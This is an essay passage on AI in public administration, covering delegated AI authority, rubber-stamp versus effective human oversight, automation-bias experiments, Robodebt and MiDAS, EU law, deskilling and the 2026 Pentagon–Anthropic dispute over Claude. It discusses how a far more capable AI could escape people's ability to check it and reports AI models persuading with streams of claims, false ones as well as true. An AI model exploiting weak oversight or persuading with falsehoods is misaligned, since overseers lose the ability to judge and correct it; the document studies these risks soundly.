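Voters could avoid Estlund's objection by putting an AI system in charge themselves. Its defenders could then cite a referendum as the source of its authority. Rost considers such an arrangement, in which the constitution limits the system to certain matters, people can override or dissolve it, and its mandate expires unless they renew it. Legislatures already give central banks and expert agencies power on similar terms, within the limits of delegation law.

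It is unclear whether voters would agree. Even a clear win in a referendum would not fully settle Estlund's question, because a majority can accept something that others have good reason to reject.

Suppose the voters of the city with the shrinking reservoir do agree. They put an AI system in charge of the water supply, with power to set prices and choose which pipes to replace. A simple majority can dismiss it at any time, and the old water department is ready to take over. In the third year, bills rise by 30%. The system explains clearly that replacing the mains now will prevent a far more expensive failure in twenty years, but nobody in the city can check its explanation.

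The arrangement seems to pass Karl Popper's test for institutions, which is whether people can remove bad rulers without bloodshed. But the voters cannot tell whether the system is a bad ruler. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that it is managing the water badly, and that bills were equally likely to rise either way. After bills rise, the chance is still one in ten, so voters who dismiss the system will probably be getting rid of a good manager, and those who keep it are simply trusting it.

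Now suppose the city also employs independent engineers, who raise the alarm 80% of the time when the system is managing badly and 10% of the time when it is managing well. If they raise it, the chance that the system is managing badly becomes

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.47

If they don't, the chance falls to about 2%. The voters have the same legal power, but now they have some idea when to use it.

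One could object that voters judge human governments badly too. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants, and that they went back to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so the prospect of dismissal affected the judges' decisions without noticeably improving them.

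But voters rarely have to judge a human government by themselves. Opposition politicians, journalists and former officials can understand what it is doing, and have reasons to point out its mistakes. Rost notes that legislators with economists on their staff can tell whether a central bank is meeting its inflation target, and can replace its leaders if it isn't. He argues that if an AI system were far more capable than everyone overseeing it, people would simultaneously lose the ability to follow its reasoning, question it and penalise it, because each depends on judging its work independently. The reply that people could revoke the system's authority therefore succeeds only where someone other than the system can still judge its work.

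Bail decisions are harder to check than they look, because courts record which released defendants fail to appear but can't record what jailed defendants would have done. The researchers could estimate this only because some judges were more lenient than others. If a single algorithm decided every case by the same rule, no lenient judge would release the people it jailed, and nobody would find out whether it was jailing the wrong ones. A city that let an algorithm decide bail would need to leave a share of cases to human judges, or release a few defendants at random, and accept that some of them would not return to court.

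## Human oversight in name and in fact

A city that leaves some bail cases to judges, or some rebate claims to clerks, often shows them its software's recommendations. Many rules on government AI also require a person to approve important decisions. How much control this gives people depends on what the approver can do before approving.

Suppose the software in the rebate office recommends refusing a family's claim because its records show four people in the home, when there are six. The clerk has 90 seconds per claim. She sees the recommendation and a summary, but not the family's letter. Her manager counts how many claims she closes, and she has to write a page of explanation whenever she disagrees with the software. She clicks "approve". The refusal carries her name, but the outcome would have been the same without her review.

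Oversight is nominal when a person must approve an output but lacks the time, knowledge, incentive or authority to reject it. Effective human control means that people can understand, refuse, change and reverse what a system proposes, and sometimes do so for good reasons. *The social consequences of AI delegation*, an opinion paper (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026), describes how supervision becomes a rubber stamp. The machine supplies the framing, the alternatives and the default answer, and the person only gives a quick endorsement.

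### What a reviewer needs

First, the clerk needs enough time. Checking 10,000 claims takes 250 hours at 90 seconds each, or 1,667 hours at ten minutes each, which is about a year's work for one person. If the office allows only 250 hours, that largely determines how carefully she will read. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks make people rely on software too much.

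She also needs information that doesn't come from the tool. With only the tool's summary, she can tell whether the recommendation follows from it, but not whether the family has four members or six. Asking a chatbot for a second opinion is a poor substitute. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch found that changing a detail in the prompt, such as the name of the minister the official was briefing, sometimes reversed the policy position that a chatbot presented as based on the best available evidence. Some guidance tells officials to include this kind of detail.

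Competent human oversight is harder to provide than it sounds. Green (2021) describes an old irony of automation in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. An agency buys a system because it outperforms the staff, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. Judging someone else's prediction can be harder than making one. Reviewers may also lose the skill if they stop doing the work themselves.

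The clerk also risks more blame for overruling the software than for following it, because if she follows it and it is wrong, she can blame the software. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites a finding that having to justify decisions to other people reduces automation bias. But the rebate office requires a page of explanation only when she disagrees with the software, which gives her a reason to agree.

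Finally, the clerk's refusal to follow the software's recommendation has to be able to change the decision. Some agencies require a supervisor to approve any override, which may stop careless ones. But if the supervisor always upholds the software's recommendation, the clerk has no real authority and will soon stop trying to override it.

When one condition for oversight is missing, an office can't make up for it by providing more of another. For example, a clerk who has all day to review a summary still can't tell from it that two family members were left out.

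### How people treat a machine's advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. People fail to act because the system raised no alarm, or they follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Early research found both in fields such as aviation, but the results for public officials are more complicated.

In experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked people in the Netherlands to make decisions about teachers. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Some were told it came from an algorithm and others from a human expert. The first experiment, with 605 participants, found no automation bias, since people followed the algorithm no more than the expert. The second, with 904, found the same, but participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a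 negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

This selective acceptance of advice occurred with both the algorithm and the expert, but not in a third experiment with 1,345 civil servants. The researchers suggested that officials had become more alert to discrimination because of a recent scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm.

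*Just like I thought* describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock system for predictive policing. The officers selectively trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations had no effect on their trust. Officers who think for themselves can catch recommendations that look wrong to them, but they are much less likely to catch ones that reflect their own prejudices, where a check on their judgment would be most useful.

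The closest recent experiment with language models involved caseworkers at non-profit organisations rather than civil servants. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles 45 difficult multiple-choice questions each about food stamps, which help poor American households buy food. Thirty-one caseworkers worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers chose beforehand which suggestions would be wrong, varying the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100% between caseworkers.

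Caseworkers working alone answered 49% of the questions correctly, and those who saw a chatbot's suggestions answered 70% correctly. An agency would be foolish to ignore such a large improvement. But even when the chatbot was right at least 96% of the time, caseworkers reached only 76%, because they rejected many correct suggestions. Wrong suggestions also did harm. On the 35 questions for which some participants saw one, it lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points from the 38% achieved by people working alone. The harm was greatest on easy questions, which three-quarters of the people working alone got right. A wrong suggestion cut that share by about two-thirds.

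The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between how accurate they thought it was and its actual accuracy was 0.04, or almost zero. They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and their agreement did not vary significantly with its quality. The test was artificial because participants were asked not to look anything up, which would be the obvious way to check in a real office.

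Paying people to be right helps somewhat. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a study that deliberately used a model that was usually wrong. People without AI answered 27% of the questions correctly. Those who could ask the model got 9% right, and a cash incentive raised this to 16%, reversing less than half of the drop.

Results like these may make professionals look worse than they are. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who often had no knowledge of the task or stake in it and earned more by working fast. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own work. Three of the nine also tested such experts, but their evidence of bias was much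 weaker.

Expertise is only part of the explanation. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) varied the incentives and the quality of the AI's suggestions, and found that people's attitudes to AI were a better predictor of how well they reviewed its work than demographic factors were. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. A department therefore can't assume that a figure from someone else's experiment applies to its own clerks.

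### The arithmetic of review

A department can work out whether review reduces errors if it knows three things. Let e be the tool's error rate, d the share of its errors that reviewers catch and correct, and f the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly overturn. The error rate after review is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first part is the tool's mistakes that get past the reviewers. The second is the mistakes that the reviewers add.

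Suppose a tool processes 10,000 rebate claims and gets 4% of them, or 400, wrong. Clerks review every claim and catch 25% of these errors, which leaves 300. They also overturn 1% of the 9,600 correct outputs, which adds 96. At 90 seconds per claim, the review takes 250 hours and reduces the total number of errors by four, from 400 to 396.

Review reduces errors only if ed is greater than (1 − e)f. In this example f has to stay below about 1.04%, so clerks who changed correct outputs very slightly more often would add more errors than they removed. The limit gets stricter as the tool gets more accurate, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to spoil.

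The caseworkers in Los Angeles did not come close to it. On the 35 questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, they answered about 19% correctly when the suggestion was wrong and about 27% incorrectly when it was right. If clerks reviewed the 10,000 claims at those rates, they would turn 400 errors into roughly 2,900. Ordinary claims should be easier than these questions, and clerks can open the file, so a real office ought to do far better. Still, Gosciak and colleagues' results show that people can benefit greatly from a tool while making its answers worse.

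Counting errors gives them all equal weight, though they are rarely equally serious. If the 100 errors the clerks corrected had wrongly denied large families a rebate, and the 96 they introduced were small overpayments, the review was well worth having.

The office could also spend its 250 hours differently. Suppose the software can pick out 1,000 doubtful claims that contain half of the 400 errors. The clerks then have 15 minutes for each claim. With the letters in front of them, they catch 60% of the errors and overturn 3% of the correct outputs. That leaves 80 errors and adds 24 new ones. With the 200 errors in the claims nobody reviewed, the total is 304. The gain depends on how well the software can identify the claims it is likely to get wrong, which the office would need to test by reviewing some of the other claims.

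The formula also shows why the number of overrides is a bad measure of control. In the first example the clerks overrule the tool 196 times, which might reassure an auditor, but nearly half of those overrides are mistakes. A perfect reviewer would overrule it 400 times. If a manager demanded 1,000 overrides to prove that the staff were thinking for themselves, at least 600 of them would be mistakes.

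### Green's case against oversight rules

Green surveyed 41 laws, bills and guidance documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise the decision-maker's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He argues that these policies can do harm.

The first problem is that people can't do what the policies ask. An agency can easily satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by adding someone to click a button. Giving that person discretion to override the algorithm doesn't solve the problem, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Measures meant to make oversight "meaningful" also fall short. Explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more, and training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

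The second step in the argument is that a safeguard that doesn't work is worse than admitting there is none. Officials who would never let a flawed algorithm decide by itself will buy it if a person has the final say, and the public will tolerate it. When something goes wrong, that person is blamed. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly incorrect. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the suppliers, who chose to deploy such a system, were more responsible than the detective who used it.

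He finds the same evasion in State v. Loomis, which let Wisconsin judges consult the COMPAS risk score. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But the score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence. If it does change sentences, it has to be good enough to justify the changes, and telling judges to use their discretion doesn't improve it.

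Other evidence counts against Green's first step. Child welfare screeners in Allegheny County see a risk score for each family, and for a time the tool showed them some miscalculated scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's account and the family's records, so a score that made no sense stood out. Green himself cites this study as an exception.

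Most bail judges in the research on overrides did worse than the algorithm they overruled. The screeners probably did well because they could see the errors they had to catch. A judge can't see in the courtroom whether a defendant will come back in three months, but a screener can see that a low score doesn't fit a file full of earlier reports, and a clerk with the family's letter can see that the correct count is six. Much of an analyst's checking is like the screener's and the clerk's, such as confirming that a cited study exists or that a bill amends the right section. Human review is likely to work for these checks and much less likely to work for forecasts.

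This narrows Green's conclusion but doesn't overturn it. He accepts that better ways of working could improve oversight, but he wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and to win public approval before using it. If an agency would consider a tool unacceptable without a reviewer, it should have to show that the reviewer catches the errors that make it unacceptable.

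### Two systems without the checks

Two governments have tried removing most of the human checking, with simple programs rather than language models.

The Australian scheme known as Robodebt was designed to find overpaid welfare benefits. Officials had long compared the income people reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. When the two didn't match, an officer would investigate and could ask the employer for payslips. From 2016 an online system took over most of this work. It prompted the person to explain the difference, and if she didn't reply or couldn't find old payslips, it divided her annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt.

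Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half. Her total earnings of A$26,000, averaged over 26 fortnights, come to A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation therefore showed her earning A$1,000 in every fortnight for which she had truthfully reported no income. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

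Bernard Murphy, the federal judge who approved a settlement in 2021, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Members of an appeals tribunal had rejected averaged debts as early as 2017, but the department neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and the rulings were not published. The practice ended only after Deanna Amato took the government to court. In November 2019 the government conceded in her case that averaging alone could not prove a debt, and it later promised refunds. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel".

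Michigan's MiDAS system accused people of unemployment fraud. From October 2013, it compared unemployment claims with employers' records, sometimes spreading a worker's earnings evenly over weeks when she had not worked. If it found a discrepancy, it sent her a questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer used. If she did not answer within ten days, the program could determine that she had committed fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefits plus interest, and the state could take it from her wages and tax refunds.

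The state later reviewed the fraud findings from the system's first two years. According to Robert Charette's 2018 account in IEEE Spectrum, 85% of the 40,195 findings made by the program alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 that involved some human work. Claimants sued in federal court in 2015, and that year the agency stopped letting the program decide fraud by itself. The agency settled the case in 2017, and a separate class action later settled for US$20 million.

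The Michigan figures are about the closest that real cases come to comparing decisions made with and without people. They suggest that human involvement helped a good deal, though staff may have handled different kinds of cases from those decided without them. The figures also support Green's argument, because no agency should accuse people of fraud using a process that is wrong 44% of the time, whether or not a person approves the accusation.

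A clerk approving each Robodebt notice would have changed little if she had seen only the averaged income figure, because the arithmetic was correct. Earlier officers could find the mistake because they could get the payslips. When Australia automated the scheme, it removed both the officers and their independent source of information, and left people on benefits to supply the evidence themselves.

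### What European law requires

European law now tries to specify what the reviewer must be able to do. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. European data protection authorities saw early that the word "solely" left a loophole, and Green notes that they said human involvement must be more than "a token gesture".

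The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. A public office whose clerks nearly always follow a score could face the same argument.

The EU's AI Act sets more detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

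These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amending law in force since July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery. The GDPR's rules already apply.

The Act does well on two things the rebate clerk lacks, competence and authority. It sets no requirement for how much time she should have, unless "support" includes time, and it does nothing about a manager who counts closed claims. It also doesn't require agencies to measure how many errors their reviewers catch. A tool that summarises consultation responses or drafts policy options would probably not count as high-risk under the Act, even though it can influence a decision that affects everyone.

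### When the adviser argues better than the reviewer

In the cases so far, the tool has only made a recommendation. A language model can also argue for its recommendation, and it does this very well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

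The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. The models beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. The debaters still trailed by 4.1 points after eight hours of coaching with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. In the fourth experiment, participants could give away part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, an AI model raised average donations to Save the Children by 21 pence, while canvassers raised them by less than 7 pence.

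The advantage seems to come from volume. The models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People hardly noticed the false claims. The correlation between the share of false claims and people's sense that the other party had made things up was only 0.05.

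Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But this decline doesn't help a council that votes within hours of reading a memo.

Applying these results to government takes some guesswork. The participants were survey volunteers talking to strangers, and the models had instructions to persuade them, which a department would not normally give its analytical tool. Officials usually know more about the subject, but the models' advantage fell only from 7.0 to 5.4 points among better-informed participants. Even without instructions to persuade, a tool that has reached a recommendation, or whose prompt reveals what the minister wants, may well produce the same stream of plausible claims to support that position.

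An official who finds such a memo convincing has therefore learned little about whether it is right. She would do better to check the few claims on which the recommendation depends against another source. She can also write down her own view before opening the memo. Green cites evidence that people use an algorithm's advice better when they make a preliminary decision first, and her written view gives her a record of where she changed her mind because of the tool.

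## Dependence on AI tools

To write down her own view before opening an AI tool's memo, an official must still be able to form one. After several years of letting software do the analysis, she may find this hard, and her department may no longer employ anyone who can do it easily.

An institution depends on a tool if giving it up would cost too much or take too long. Suppose a water department could replace its forecasting system for $50,000, but the work would take eight months. That delay would be a nuisance in a wet year, but in a drought, with a decision on restrictions due in three weeks, the department would need the existing system however much money it had.

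An accountant relies on her calculator without being dependent on it, because she could replace it within an hour and check sums on paper in the meantime. Modern cities are dependent on electricity by this definition, because they could not give it up. This dependence is tolerable because hospitals have generators, one company's power works as well as another's, and everyone notices a power cut at once. Unlike electricity, an AI tool for policy analysis influences what a council concludes about water prices, and its advice can get worse without anyone noticing. Fourie and colleagues add that suppliers often switch such tools on by default and can change the terms without notice, so policymakers may come to rely on them without knowing it.

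A tool can become hard to give up for four reasons. Individual analysts may lose the skill to do the work themselves. The organisation may have too few analysts left, or no budget to hire more, even if those who remain are as good as ever. Only one company may be able to provide what the organisation needs. Officials may also be unable to assess the tool without relying on it. An organisation can have some of these problems without the others. For example, a ministry with excellent analysts can still be unable to leave its supplier.

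### How a department becomes dependent

In a hypothetical department, 40 analysts assess 2,000 housing grant applications a week, or 50 each. The department buys an AI tool that does most of the work, and families get their answers sooner. The manager has more analysts than she needs and a tight budget, so she stops filling vacancies. If four analysts leave each year, 12 remain after seven years, even though the department has not dismissed anyone.

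The junior posts will probably go first, because the tool handles simple cases best. New analysts used to learn on those cases. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026) describes a similar problem in software, arguing that generative AI disrupts the path by which Google Summer of Code brings newcomers into open-source projects. In the grants department, the effect would appear years later, when experienced analysts retire and nobody has learned enough to replace them. With fewer people able to check the tool, the department would check less. It would also start giving the tool difficult cases to avoid a queue. Each of these decisions may be sensible when the manager makes it.

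Now suppose the supplier withdraws the tool. The 12 remaining analysts are out of practice and work at 80% of their former speed, so they can handle

12 × 50 × 0.8 = 480

cases a week, which is 24% of the original number. The backlog grows by 1,520 cases a week and reaches nearly 40,000 in six months.

Most of the shortfall comes from missing staff rather than lost skill. If the 12 remaining analysts had kept their full speed, they would handle 600 cases a week, only 120 more. If all 40 had stayed and slowed to 80% of full speed, they would handle 1,600. Refresher courses for the remaining 12 would address the smaller part of the shortfall, though skill also affects the number of mistakes, which these figures exclude.

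Hiring people again would lower the department's output at first. If each of the 12 spends a quarter of her time training recruits, output falls from 480 cases a week to 360 until the recruits can contribute.

### Evidence on lost skills

The best-known evidence that experienced people lose skills comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using such software routinely. They compared examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 95% confidence interval for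 the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

This result is worrying because a missed adenoma can become a cancer. But the examinations were not randomized, and the patients examined without AI after the software arrived may have differed from those examined before. The review found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skills in this way.

A Norwegian trial looked for the same effect and didn't find it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of the software.

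| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The figures measure how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that the inexperienced doctors did about as well after they stopped using the software as before they started, so they had neither gained nor lost skill from using it.

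Odds ratios, which divide the odds of finding a growth afterwards by the odds before, allow a closer comparison of the two studies. The estimate was 0.69 in the Polish study and 0.93 for the experienced doctors in the Norwegian one (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a fall as large as the Polish one looks unlikely among those Norwegian doctors. But the studies counted different growths, and the Norwegian one had only six experienced doctors. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on their own than those who had trained without it, though the study covered only six doctors.

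There is better evidence that AI can stop people learning a skill in the first place. In a randomised trial at Anthropic, an AI company, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software developers to complete short tasks with a programming library they didn't know, and gave some of them an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, without AI, the developers who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which is the skill a person most needs to check an AI system's work. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things scored much higher than those who had it write the code. The assistant saved the developers little time on the tasks.

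Other studies also suggest that the way people use AI matters. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask for AI help. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and people asked more often when it was cheap. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete. Most users improved more slowly if their practice showed signs of AI use, but those linked to two elite contests did not. The paper suggests that contests which forbid AI select people who use it to support their practice rather than replace it. Another possibility is that very talented programmers improve however they practise.

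None of these studies tested policy analysts. Spotting growths on a screen is a visual skill that doctors practise many times a week, while an analyst may judge a difficult causal claim only a few times a month. The Polish result is therefore weak evidence of how quickly an analyst would lose her skill. If she did lose it, she would take longer to notice, because no laboratory checks her memos for what she missed. The coding and puzzle experiments involve reasoning more like an analyst's, but they tested learning over short periods rather than over a career.

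The experiments with bail judges and caseworkers are closer to government work, but they measured how well people performed with a tool's advice, not after losing it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a wider gap in the research. Large datasets on AI use contain millions of observations but usually don't record whether anyone learned anything, and the experiments that measure learning have about a thousand participants at most. On present evidence, a department should worry more about junior analysts who never learn to analyse a policy than about experienced analysts who forget how.

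### The US Department of War and Claude

In 2026, a dispute over Claude, Anthropic's language model, showed what can happen when a government wants to leave a supplier it depends on. American defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and until early 2026 it was the only AI model the Pentagon had authorised for classified work. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), later described a "whoa moment" when its leaders realised they might be "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative" (Fortune, 2026).

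Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Department of War wanted to use it for "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met the company on 24 February and gave it three days to agree. He said he had many other vendors to choose from. If Anthropic refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He would have had little need for the second threat if another vendor could easily have replaced Anthropic.

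Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave agencies "like the Department of War" six months. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, and that the company would keep serving the department for up to six months. In early March the department's chief information officer gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Contractors had the same period to stop using them on the department's work, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The chief information officer would consider exemptions only for critical national security work for which "no viable alternative exists".

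Many civilian agencies stopped using Claude within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it at once, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. Staff at the Department of Health and Human Services were told on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". This was sensible, but the department would have been better off doing it before it had to switch Claude off. The civilian agencies seem to have relied on Claude without being dependent on it, though the speed of the shutdown doesn't show how much work they lost.

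The Department of War took much longer. Its chief digital and AI officer said it would take more than a month even to begin the phase-out, according to Mint's *Anthropic shut out of US defence deals?*. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, a defence contractor, said that swapping the models themselves was simple. The work around them was harder. Parameter reports that one contractor estimated that recertifying replacements for classified networks could take 12 to 18 months, and that some staff went back to querying data by hand in Excel. Others delayed the switch or prepared to return to Claude, which they thought was better than the alternatives, according to Air Force Times (2026). A procurement lawyer quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon* said most suppliers would find it very hard to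 certify that they had removed Anthropic from their entire supply chain.

On 11 September, more than a week after the 180 days ran out, the department was still moving classified work off Claude and expected to finish by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). It has since told MeriTalk that it no longer uses Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). The department therefore stopped using Claude sooner than the contractor had predicted, although stopping is easier than replacing everything Claude did. But it could not stop at once, even though the president wanted an immediate halt across the government.

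A tool's price is a poor guide to these costs. According to *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026), federal agencies could buy Claude for $1 per user under a government-wide deal, which Anthropic extended by a month in September. An agency that budgets only $1 per user has set nothing aside for retraining staff, rebuilding software or certifying a replacement.

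### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, which reached different results under different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March. On 27 August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and that the supply-chain designation was arbitrary. The National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW* notes that her ruling does not require anyone to keep using Claude.

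The D.C. Circuit considered a separate designation under a broader 2018 law. In April it refused to suspend this designation, noting that the department had not stopped contractors from using Claude for other customers, although Hegseth's announcement had suggested it would. On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

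The courts also considered how much power a supplier keeps after delivering a model. Michael had written that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Judge Lin found this unsupported because undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the department deployed it. The D.C. Circuit majority replied that Anthropic shapes every new version through training, and that the department could not use systems that stay "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

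Both points seem right. A government that runs a model on its own computers is fairly safe from suddenly losing it. But AI models become outdated quickly, and the government will need the supplier's cooperation again if it wants next year's model.

The judges and the groups that briefed them disagreed about who should set the terms. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a fellow of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues that a company cannot embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Elected governments have a much better claim than companies to decide how to fight a war. But according to Bot Mutiny, Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. A supplier that fears that designation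 may be less willing to tell officials what its model cannot safely do.

The conflict would be easier to resolve if the department had several good suppliers, because it could buy elsewhere without punishing anyone. Anthropic's chief executive had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor. It has made agreements with OpenAI and xAI, which should leave it less dependent on any one company. Having more suppliers would not help an office that had also lost its analysts.

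A city's water department would probably find it easier to switch AI models than the Pentagon did, since it has no classified networks to certify. But it would have fewer engineers to do the work, and it could not threaten its supplier with the Defense Production Act.

### When officials need the tool to judge the tool

The Department of War could still assess Claude independently. Before it approved a new version, the department and outside cloud companies tested the model on realistic tasks and compared its answers with those of other models and people. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

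A council can't make the same comparison if it no longer employs anyone who can forecast water demand. It might ask the tool how reliable its own forecasts are, or buy a second model to check the first. The second model would help, but it would miss mistakes that both models make. Suppose each model makes a serious mistake in 10% of memos. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on only 1% of memos. If they share half their mistakes, both are wrong on 5%, and the council may take their agreement as confirmation. When they disagree, someone still has to work out which is right.

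Relying on a tool for judgement also makes the other kinds of dependence harder to notice. A council that cannot assess its tool does not know how much it would lose without it, or whether a cheaper one would do as well. Asking the people who use it may not settle the question, since the caseworkers in Los Angeles could hardly tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. Pentagon staff may have been right that Claude was better than its competitors, but their preference is weaker evidence than the department's own tests.

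### The cost of refusing good tools

Governments could avoid these problems by not using AI tools, but people would suffer. With AI, the inexperienced Norwegian doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in about 76 more of every 1,000 examinations. If a hospital withheld the software to protect its doctors' skills, the inexperienced ones would probably miss more polyps. Without a chatbot like the one that helped the caseworkers in Los Angeles, more poor families could get wrong answers about their benefits.

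Refusing to use AI could also leave a government weaker than the companies it regulates. Suppose a water company uses AI to produce a 3,000-page investment plan that argues for higher bills, and the regulator has six analysts and two months to respond. If the analysts can't use similar tools, they may have time to read only the company's summary and check a few of its figures. The regulator would then depend on the company's analysis, which is worse than depending on a software supplier with no stake in water bills. A regulator of AI companies would have an even harder problem, because the best tools for examining those companies may be the companies' own products.

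A department that becomes dependent on a tool may still be better off with it. Suppose the 28 analysts whom the grants department did not replace would each have cost $100,000 a year. The tool then saves $2.8 million a year, before subtracting its price. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance each year of losing the tool for six months, which would create a backlog of 39,520 cases. The expected number of delayed cases is then about 3,950 a year, so the savings outweigh the risk as long as the average delay does less than about $700 of harm.

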